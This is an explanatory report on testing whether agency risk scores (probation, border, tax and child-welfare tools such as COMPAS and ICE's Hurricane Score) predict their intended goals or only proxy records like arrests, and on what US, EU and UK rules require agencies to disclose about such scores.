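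Police inside the country can't stop drivers at random to see what the algorithm misses. At the border, officers can search vehicles without suspicion, so the agency could search a random sample of arriving cars and compare the results with the algorithm's flags, much like the tax authority's random audits. This would measure the system's accuracy well for cars crossing at official border posts, but less well for drivers on inland roads, where smugglers may travel differently.

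## Tests for when the true outcome is never observed

A border officer who opens a car boot learns whether it holds drugs, but a probation department may never learn whether someone it didn't visit was violent, because the violence may not reach its files. As the two-worlds example showed, no calculation on those files alone can show whether the department ranked people correctly. The tests in this section therefore also require an assumption, an inspection, a change in the records or some other addition. Some can expose a particular fault even though nobody ever sees the true outcome.

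### Naming an outcome the score should not predict

Coston proposes a four-step test for when an analyst suspects that a score is predicting something other than its intended outcome. The analyst names a rival outcome, which the score should not be predicting, and compares it with a recorded outcome that is an acceptable stand-in for the goal.

1. The analyst chooses the rival and the acceptable outcome. In a test of a depression questionnaire, for example, the rival might be anxiety, which often occurs alongside depression but needs different treatment.
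2. Using cases set aside for this purpose, the analyst converts the score into a probability of each outcome. This calibration fits a separate S-shaped curve for each one, so that a given score might mean a 20% chance of the first and a 35% chance of the second.
3. For each person in a fresh set of cases, the analyst computes the loss, a measure of how far each probability was from what happened. With squared error, a 20% prediction has a loss of 0.64 if the outcome occurs (0.8 squared) and 0.04 if it does not (0.2 squared).
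4. The analyst subtracts each person's loss on the acceptable outcome from the loss on the rival. A statistical test then checks whether these differences tend to be above zero, which would mean that the score predicts the acceptable outcome better.

The analyst starts by assuming that the score predicts the rival outcome at least as well as the acceptable one. The score passes only if the data give strong evidence against this assumption. Coston limits the chance of a false pass to 5%. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the analyst ranks each person's losses across all the outcomes and checks whether the rival tends to have the largest loss.

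### Law students and defendants

Coston first applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test and undergraduate grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the rival was gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It did not pass when the rival was race, because race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second model, which Coston trained to hide race, did not pass either.

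The race result is hard to interpret because about 93% of the students were white. A model that gave every student a 93% chance of being white would have an average squared error of only 0.065. The same approach gives 0.25 for grades above or below the median, where each result is equally likely. A score with no information about race could therefore have a lower loss on race than on grades. Coston presents calibration as a way to stop differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but calibration doesn't remove this distortion.

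Another of Coston's checks suggests that the problem is real. It used high family income, a category with about 8% of applicants, as the rival. The model could barely tell these applicants from the rest (AUC 0.54), yet it did not pass, with a lower loss on income than on grades for 92% of applicants. That is about the share who were not in the high-income category.

Like the loss, the first model's AUC supports the concern about race. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, and AUC is unaffected by how common an outcome is. For the model trained to hide race, the AUC for race fell to 0.64, close to its AUCs for final grades and the bar exam. That model may have failed the test more because of the share of white students than because of the model itself. An analyst can guard against this by checking how much each prediction improves on giving everyone the base rate.

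The second application was COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending. Coston used data from Broward County, Florida, and took rearrest within two years as the acceptable outcome, while stressing that it is a poor measure of crime. The rival outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The score's AUC was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race, so the usual accuracy figures don't clearly show which of the three it tracks.

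COMPAS did not pass with age as the rival. Under-25s were less common than rearrests in these data, so the base-rate problem may have contributed. With race as the rival, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 limit that Coston used to account for running two tests. But the paper's appendix lists the same comparison as a pass with a p-value near zero, so the race result is weak evidence either way.

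### What a pass and a non-pass mean

A pass means only that the score predicts the acceptable outcome better than it predicts the named rival. The score may still predict something else unwanted that nobody named, and the acceptable outcome may itself be a bad measure of the goal. In the earlier two-group example, a model that predicted arrests very well could pass against many rivals while sending every visit to the less violent group. Coston acknowledges this limit and recommends using the test alongside others.

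A non-pass is inconclusive because the score may really be predicting the rival, or the analyst may have too few cases to show otherwise. The test limits false passes to 5% but does not limit how often a sound score fails to pass. Coston advises collecting more data first and, if the result persists, reconsidering the choice of target. An agency that instead adjusts its model until one version passes learns very little, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

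### Prior agency contacts as the rival

Critics often suspect that child-protection and police scores identify people the agency already knows. An agency could test this by comparing the scores with the number of prior contacts. The figures below are invented to show how the test would work.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 people the probation department supervises are arrested for violence within two years. The analysts label the 500 people with the most prior contacts as having "many contacts". This cut-off makes both outcomes equally common, which avoids the base-rate problem. They then compare two scores that use the same three bands.

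| Band | People | Score 1: later arrests | Score 1: many contacts | Score 2: later arrests | Score 2: many contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 200 | 350 | 250 | 150 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 200 | 120 | 200 | 200 |
| Low | 5,000 | 100 | 30 | 50 | 150 |
| Average squared error | | 0.0448 | 0.0374 | 0.0427 | 0.0463 |

Giving everyone a 5% chance would produce an error of 0.0475 for either outcome. Score 1 reduces that error much more for contacts than for arrests, so it can't pass. Score 2 does better on arrests, and with this many people it would pass. The department's usual figures would hardly distinguish the two, since precision in the high band is 20% for Score 1 and 25% for Score 2.

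Contacts may reflect real risk, since neighbours call the police about violent homes and teachers report injured children. Coston therefore expects even a valid score to correlate somewhat with contacts. A score fails Coston's test only when it predicts the rival at least as well as it predicts the acceptable outcome.

That answer is incomplete when the acceptable outcome is a noisy record. Whether a particular assault leads to an arrest depends partly on luck, such as whether a witness comes forward. Contacts build up over many years, so some of the luck averages out, and they could track danger more closely than a single arrest does. A score that measured danger perfectly would then predict contacts better than arrests and fail the test. Contacts are also easier to predict than a future event because they are in the past and often among the model's inputs.

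An agency can reduce the problem by counting only the contacts it started itself, such as stops during routine patrols. These contacts depend more on where officers were working and less on calls from worried neighbours. Even then, if the score does not pass the test, the agency would have reason to investigate further, but not to conclude that the score is invalid.

### How large a recording difference would overturn a conclusion?

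In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst takes a conclusion drawn from the records and works out how unequal the recording would have to be to reverse it. This does not require an alternative outcome measure.

For a simple ranking, this takes one division, as in the two-group example. If 6% of people in one district have a recorded violent offence and 2% in another, the first district is really more violent unless its recording rate is more than three times the second's. Arrest rates for simple assault differed about twofold between Memphis and Nashville. A difference of that size would not reverse the district ranking, but it would reverse the two-group ranking of 3% against 2%, where the limit was 1.5.

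*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies the same reasoning to claims about racial fairness. A common check is whether Black and white defendants with the same score have the same rearrest rate. COMPAS scores pass this check in data from Broward County. The researchers asked how many white defendants would have to be "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended but were not arrested, for the scores to fail the check if it used reoffending instead of rearrest.

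The answer was 20, if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10, where the gap between the groups was already largest. That arrangement is extreme, but the number rose only to 30 when the researchers limited how many hidden recidivists could share one score. Anyone who cites the rearrest figures as proof that COMPAS treats the races equally as a predictor of crime is therefore assuming that crime is recorded almost perfectly equally across races.

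The analysis can also weaken a finding of bias. Using Pennsylvania sentencing data, Fogliato and colleagues built a score that overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest compared with Black offenders' risk. The gap was large and statistically clear. But there would be no such gap in predicting reoffending if 1,001 white offenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders in the data, had reoffended without being arrested. In that case, correcting the score to fit the arrest records could make it less accurate at predicting reoffending.

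Both examples assume that the extra hidden offenders are white. The researchers assumed this for simplicity, and their method also works without it. The assumption is plausible for drug crime, because surveys they cite suggest that white people use or sell drugs at least as often as Black people, who are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For robbery and assault, however, the later study of police incident reports found higher arrest rates for white offenders, which would put more of the hidden offenders in the Black group. An analyst should therefore run the calculation in both directions.

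Because the method makes no assumptions about who the hidden recidivists are, it gives a wide range of possible answers. COMPAS predicts white defendants' rearrests with an AUC of about 0.69. If 5% of white defendants are hidden recidivists, the AUC for reoffending could be from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% are, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, it could be from 0.51 (barely better than guessing) to 0.84.

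A sensitivity analysis shows how unequal recording would have to be to overturn a conclusion. It can't show how unequal recording really is, so someone with outside knowledge has to judge whether a difference that large is plausible. If a conclusion holds under a fivefold difference in recording rates, a critic would need evidence of an even larger one to dispute it. A conclusion that 20 missing arrests could overturn needs independent support.

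### Assumptions that link the label to the goal

Some methods go further and try to correct the label. They need a measurement-error model, which is an explicit assumption about how the true outcome turns into the recorded one. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, start from this one:

q(x) = (1 − β) × p(x) + α × [1 − p(x)].

As before, p(x) is the true rate and q(x) is the rate in the records. The false-negative rate β is 1 minus the recording rate, and the false-positive rate α is the chance of a mistaken record. The only change from the earlier formula is that α and β no longer vary with x.

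That difference matters because error rates that are the same for everyone leave people in the right order as long as α and β add up to less than 1. The correction can therefore change the size of the scores but not their order. An agency that uses this model to defend its ranking has assumed that error rates are the same for everyone, which critics dispute.

The model is still useful for estimating how much harm there is. It has two unknowns, α and β, so the analyst needs two facts, which Guerdan and colleagues call anchors, to solve it. One possible anchor is a type of person with no risk, whose recorded rate must equal α. Another is a type of person certain to have the outcome, whose recorded rate must equal 1 − β. A third is the true average rate, which might come from a survey.

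Suppose the lowest recorded rate in a county is 1%, among people who everyone agrees pose no risk, so α is 1%. The average recorded rate is 5%, and a survey puts the true average at 10%. Solving the equation gives 1 − β = 41%, so the records capture 41% of true events. Someone with a recorded risk of 21% then has a true risk of 50%.

A third anchor provides a partial check on the assumptions. If the analysts also assumed that some people were certain to be violent, those people should have a recorded rate of 41%. If the highest recorded rate were 25%, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong. For violence, it would probably be the assumption of certainty, since hardly anyone is sure to commit an assault within two years.

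Guerdan and colleagues' main contribution is to let the proxy's error rates depend on what the agency did. They reanalysed the hospital data in which spending stood in for medical need. Across all patients, the false-positive rate was 37% and the false-negative rate 38%. Among patients in the care programme, the rates were 64% and 13%. This is consistent with closer supervision leading to more spending on equally sick patients. Police visits could have a similar effect on the records of people on probation. If so, a single error rate for everyone would be wrong even if officers treated everyone they visited alike.

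Researchers tested a correction for this on artificial data, where they knew the true outcomes. A model trained on the true outcomes classified 77% of cases correctly. The corrected model reached 73% to 75% when given the real error rates, but only 65% to 69% when it had to estimate them. A model that ignored both the recording errors and the effect of past decisions scored between 47% and 56%. The correction was worth making, although the test conditions were favourable because the anchor assumptions held exactly.

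An agency has no record of the true outcome to check its risk score against. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that analysts can test a prediction model on cases they held back, but can't test a measurement model this way because the held-back cases lack the true outcome too. Analysts can partly address this by training a model on one recorded outcome and testing it on several others. Agreement across these outcomes is weak evidence if they share a source, as rearrest, reconviction and return to prison do.

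The same paper describes a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which an agency can do before it collects any data. Staff imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. A probation officer might answer that perfect arrest predictions would still miss men who beat partners too frightened to call the police. The test can help staff identify which second measure or rival outcome to look for, but it can't measure how much the label misses.

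### Checking unflagged cases at random

An inspection can replace much of this guesswork when the harm already exists and an inspector can see it, as with a false benefit claim or an unsafe building. An inspector can't observe an assault that someone may commit next year.

Suppose an agency has 100,000 unflagged cases, checks 300 at random and finds no harm in any of them. If the true rate of harm were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives approximately the same limit.

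One percent of 100,000 unflagged cases is still 1,000 missed cases. The sample is even less informative about rarer harms. If one in 1,000 unflagged cases involves serious harm, the agency has missed 100 such cases, but 300 random checks would have a 74% chance of finding none of them.

| Random checks, all negative | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Missed cases still possible among 100,000 |
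|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These limits also determine the recall the agency can claim. If it found 200 true cases among the people it flagged, 300 clean checks would show only that recall is at least about 17% (200 of a possible 1,200 cases). With 3,000 clean checks, the minimum rises to 67%.

An estimate based on a few positive cases is still imprecise. If inspectors find harm in three of 300 checks, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 200 to 2,900 missed cases per 100,000. These figures assume that inspectors detect all harm. If they detect only half, the upper limits double.

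An agency can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling some groups more heavily, such as people just below the threshold or districts with suspected under-recording. It must then give the results from those groups proportionally less weight. Everyone still needs some chance of selection, or the agency will learn nothing from the sample about the people left out.

### The cost of inspecting people without suspicion

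Random checks fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. If a harm affects one family in 1,000, an agency would have to investigate 3,000 families to find about three cases. If investigators wrongly reported harm in 1% of the other families, they would also make about 30 false findings. A false finding might lead a child-protection agency to take a child from a safe home.

The law also limits such checks. Police in the United States generally need specific grounds for suspicion to search someone, so they can't search homes at random to evaluate a risk score. A tax authority can audit taxpayers at random, as the earlier audit study showed, because everyone who files a return already has a duty to justify it. Liu and colleagues warn that collecting new data on the people a system is used to assess can raise serious privacy and consent problems, especially in criminal justice and child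 welfare.

One argument for random checks is that they spread the burden of investigation evenly. An agency that never checks at random still investigates people, but it chooses them with a score whose errors it can't measure. The argument is strongest when the check is mild, such as a request for a payslip, and weak when officers enter someone's home.

Agencies can often choose a less intrusive test. Specialists could review a random sample of existing files without contacting anyone, though they would miss whatever the files omit. An anonymous survey can estimate how much violence goes unreported in each district. Asking for volunteers avoids compulsion, but people with something to hide are likely to refuse. An agency could also promise not to penalise anyone for what a random check reveals. That might be acceptable if the check finds a small overpayment, but not if it finds an injured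 child.

### When the records change

A change in how an agency records events can expose under-recording without inspections. In the two-group example, the records contained 20 violent acts in group A and 30 in group B. Suppose police introduce an online reporting form in group A's district, and the number of recorded violent acts in group A rises to 32 over the next period of the same length.

If the true amount of violence did not change and the form brought no false reports, police had previously recorded at most 20 out of 32 acts, or 62.5%. Group A's true rate was then at least 3.2%, rather than the recorded 2%. This rules out the possibility that police recorded everything and A was the safer group at 2%. It does not prove that A should come first, because police may also have missed violence in group B.

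Something else may have changed when the form was introduced. Violence might have risen at the same time, for example, perhaps because summer was starting. Analysts can compare the district with a similar one that did not get the form, or look at hospital visits for assault. If those visits held steady while police records jumped, that would suggest the form caused the jump.

New data sources can reveal differences in recording too. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate speeding in different neighbourhoods. The number of tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after the researchers allowed for these estimates.

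An agency can also run its model twice on the same people, with and without a particular data source. If each version flags 100 people but only 55 appear on both lists, the results depend heavily on that source. The comparison can't show which list is better, since more data can make a ranking worse, but specialists could assess the 45 people unique to each list without knowing which version flagged them.

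### What each condition makes detectable

The options differ in what they can find, and an agency may have more than one of them.

| What the agency has | What becomes detectable | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A second measure of the goal | Whether people with the same score differ in real danger or need, and in which direction | Errors that the second measure shares with the label |
| A random sample of cases, with inspection | How much harm the score misses, within limits set by the number of checks | Harms too rare for the sample, and anything inspectors can't see |
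| A change in recording practice or data source | Whether the scores follow recording, and sometimes a minimum for past under-recording | Which ranking is right, and any real change that happened at the same time |
| A named rival outcome | Whether the score predicts an acceptable recorded outcome better than that rival | Other rivals, and whether the acceptable outcome matches the goal |
| None of these | How well the score predicts its label, and how large a recording difference would reverse a conclusion | Whether a difference that large exists |

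## Official documents: what agencies must disclose about the target

To run any of the tests in the previous section, an outsider needs to know the target label, and usually has to get it from documents the agency wrote. The outsider also needs to know the mission objective and why the agency chose that label. Most of the documents that governments now require state the objective, but far fewer explain the choice of label.

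### The American inventory

US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, sets out what the list contains in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies describe the problem each system should solve, its expected benefits, its outputs and the data used to train or evaluate it. There is no field for which outcome the model learned to predict or why the agency chose it.

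Some entries reveal the label anyway. ICE used a model called the Hurricane Score to help decide how closely to supervise people living in the community during their immigration cases. DHS states in its inventory that the model learned from closed cases which patterns went with absconding, and that it gave each person a score from 1 to 5. An auditor would still need to know what counted as absconding. If one missed check-in was enough, people with more check-ins had more chances to be labeled as absconding.

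ICE began using the score in 2019, and DHS listed it as retired in July 2026. Agencies need to list a retired system only once more, so this unusually informative entry may soon drop out of the current inventory.

A system's absence from the list is weak evidence that an agency doesn't use it. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS at first left out 66 systems, including ICE's facial recognition. According to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), 65 of the IRS's 126 AI uses were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research.

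### M-25-21 and the "principal basis" test

Agencies have stricter duties for high-impact AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21, defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

An agency must test such a system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system and train its operators. It must also provide human oversight, a way to appeal where appropriate, and a way for users and the public to comment. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

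The impact assessment covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with existing practice, and whether the data suit that purpose. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk. Vought tells agencies to update the assessment "using target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". This is the closest the memo comes to addressing the proxy gap, but Vought doesn't explain the phrase, and an agency could argue that an arrest is a real-world outcome. Agencies don't have to publish the assessment. The public inventory includes questions about whether they completed one and what impacts they identified.

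Law-enforcement uses of AI such as individual risk assessments, crime forecasts and vehicle tracking are listed as presumed high-impact. An official can overturn the presumption by determining in writing that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision.

A tool that only ranks work can fall outside the definition this way. Suppose it ranks 1,000 leads and officers have time to investigate 100. Officers then base whatever they do about those 100 people on the investigation. Nobody makes a formal decision about the other 900, even though they weren't investigated because of the ranking. A footnote in the memo allows for AI that is part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. Yet the memo's description of AI risks includes tools that merely inform a decision and cases where nobody notices that a decision was made.

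The definition doesn't require agencies to exempt such tools. A decision can have more than one principal basis, and under the memo, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. DHS classed the Hurricane Score as high-impact even though DHS official Eric Hysen had written that the score informed human decisions but did not make them (Fortune, 2024).

DHS often reads the definition more narrowly. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department called high-impact and 46 that it had presumed were high-impact but then determined were not. DHS excluded most of the 46, including ELITE, on the grounds that the AI played only a supporting role. M-25-21 also applies only to the parts of a system that rely on AI, which may explain why ELITE's entry omits the map.

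The memo also applies only to federal agencies, so it does not cover a city police force or a county probation department. Its definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, such as a checklist that adds up points, even though such a checklist can have the same proxy gap as a trained model.

### What changed in 2026

As of late June 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda included no replacement for M-25-21. OMB's later AI memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), deals with contracts for language models.

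In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, interpreted the definition narrowly for agencies' hiring tools. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the office's advice that an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, "evaluates the decisional logic" and adopts the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without being subject to the safeguards.

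If law-enforcement agencies adopted the same interpretation, their officials would have to know what a score predicts, since nobody can evaluate its logic without knowing that. But they would still review only the flagged cases.

Agencies also changed how they classified their systems. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes DHS's July update, which came three months late. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking app without giving a reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE moved a number-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard answers too. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and meet other conditions. But the department also upgraded one airport-security tool to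 high-impact and filled in most of the missing information elsewhere.

The FBI had not completed the required practices for any of the nine deployed high-impact systems it disclosed in January, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau said a review board tests every system.

Inspectors examined five high-impact IRS systems that help select cases. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality testing. Staff said they had checked the data and found them fit for use. But all five systems get data from a warehouse whose web page includes advice not to rely on the warehouse in place of the source systems for operational decisions. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026.

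Without a record, an outsider can't tell whether anyone asked if a score has the right target. Missing paperwork doesn't prove that the target is wrong, though, and an agency can complete every form for a score with the wrong target.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the target more directly. Article 10 requires the developer of a high-risk system to set out its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The developer must also assess the availability, quantity and suitability of the data it needs. The probation department's supplier would have to state its assumption that arrests represent violence and explain why they are a suitable measure. In the technical documentation, the developer must also state what the system optimises for and give reasons for the main design choices. Developers keep this documentation for regulators and don't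 have to publish it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties. The first new date, 2 December 2027, is for the uses the Act lists individually, including many in policing, welfare and migration. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

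Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" leaves many individual scores outside the ban, and maps of predicted burglaries are generally not covered either. The ban does not depend on whether a score predicts crimes or arrests.

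The Act is stricter than M-25-21 about tools that only assist officials. A developer may argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but this exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

Outsiders will learn little about police systems from the EU's public register. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries state the system's intended purpose but leave out the summary of inputs and operating logic that other high-risk entries contain. A regulator who wants to know which label the system was trained to predict would have to ask for the technical documentation.

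Even then, the Act leaves open how developers should check their data for bias. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used seven datasets to test which data faults matter most. They removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and tested the models on unaltered data. Wrong labels tended to cause more discrimination than missing people. This supports putting more effort into checking labels, although the unaltered labels may still be inaccurate, since one dataset uses recorded reoffending, which can differ from actual reoffending.

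Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measures that developers can calculate without outside information. It could help them find suspicious patterns, but it can't solve the two-worlds problem.

### Britain's transparency standard

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form that public bodies complete and publish. It includes questions about why an organisation uses a tool, what alternatives it considered, what the model's task is, and which data the developers used. Full answers will usually reveal the target label, but the form has no separate question about why the organisation chose it.

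The standard is mandatory for central government departments and their public-facing agencies. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, which can include ranking tools. It is voluntary for police forces and councils. Hampshire and Thames Valley police, for example, published a record for a tool that assesses domestic-abuse risk. In Bristol, where reviewers could not find the source code, the standard did not require the police or the council to publish even a short description of the tool.

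The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, publishes guidance on assessing data-driven tools. In January 2026, a government white paper set out plans for national testing. It proposed a centre, Police.AI, to help forces adopt AI and to keep a registry of their tools and the steps taken to check that each one is reliable. Central testing could spare each force from judging its own models, but it would reveal a proxy gap only if the testers compared scores with something other than police records.

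| Document | Mission objective | Target label | Reason for the label | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory | Yes | Sometimes | No field for it | Public, with exceptions |
| US impact assessment | Yes | Not expressly required | Partly, through the suitability of the data | The agency and its overseers |
| EU technical documentation | Yes | Yes, in effect | Yes, in effect | The developer and regulators |
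| EU register, police entries | Yes | No | No | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| UK transparency record | Yes | Usually | No separate question | Public, with exceptions |

### Gaming and operational security

Agencies argue that offenders could use published details to avoid detection, and that disclosure could endanger officers or investigations. US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold law-enforcement techniques if publication could help people evade the law. But OMB tells agencies to withhold only the details they can't release, and prohibits them from hiding a system to avoid embarrassment or to conceal inefficiency or lawbreaking.

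The argument for secrecy is strong for some facts. A smuggler who learns which routes trigger a stop can take another road, and a burglar with tonight's patrol map can avoid the marked areas. The same goes for exact thresholds, the weight of each input and the names on a list.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the target label. Someone planning an assault gains almost nothing from learning that a model predicts "arrest for a violent offence within two years", because he already wants to avoid arrest. The tax authority has a better case. If it announced that it looks mainly for overclaimed credits, business owners might conclude they could safely hide income. But they could draw much the same conclusion from published audit rates, and the agency could reduce the risk by auditing some of them at random.

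Secrecy also hurts the agency, because outsiders often have the second measure it lacks. Hospital researchers can't compare injuries with a violence score if they don't know that the score exists or what it predicts. Agencies could publish the objective, the label, the reason for choosing it and overall test results, and show the sensitive details only to an auditor bound by confidentiality. They could publish patrol maps later, once the maps no longer help anyone avoid the police.

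### The minimum audit record

An auditor needs enough information to reconstruct what the agency predicted, how it used the predictions and what it could have known about its errors. For the hypothetical probation department, the record would contain the following.

| Item | What the department would write down or keep | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mission objective | Prevent homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault by supervised people | Whether staff use the score for its stated purpose |
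| Target label | Arrest for one of these offences within two years, with the source of the arrest data | What the accuracy figures count |
| Reason for the label | The alternatives considered, and whether cost, law or missing data ruled them out | Whether availability determined the choice |
| People covered | Everyone on probation, with the date of each person's data | Who could never receive a score |
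| Model versions | Code, inputs, training data and every change of data source | Whether the scores changed when the data did |
| Use of the score | The threshold, the number of visits available and any staff overrides | Who missed a visit because of rank |
| Case log | Scores for everyone, attempted visits, and how each later offence came to light | Whether visits created the records that seemed to confirm the score |
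| Evidence on missed cases | Second measures, random checks and known differences in recording rates | How large the proxy gap might be |

The case log has to include people the department did not visit, because an auditor can't calculate recall without them.

Staff should write down the reason for the label when they choose it, because a later explanation may reflect what they have since learned. The department needs a contract that gives it and its auditors access to a supplier's code and test data. It should keep the whole record after it retires the model, at least for as long as people can challenge decisions the score influenced.
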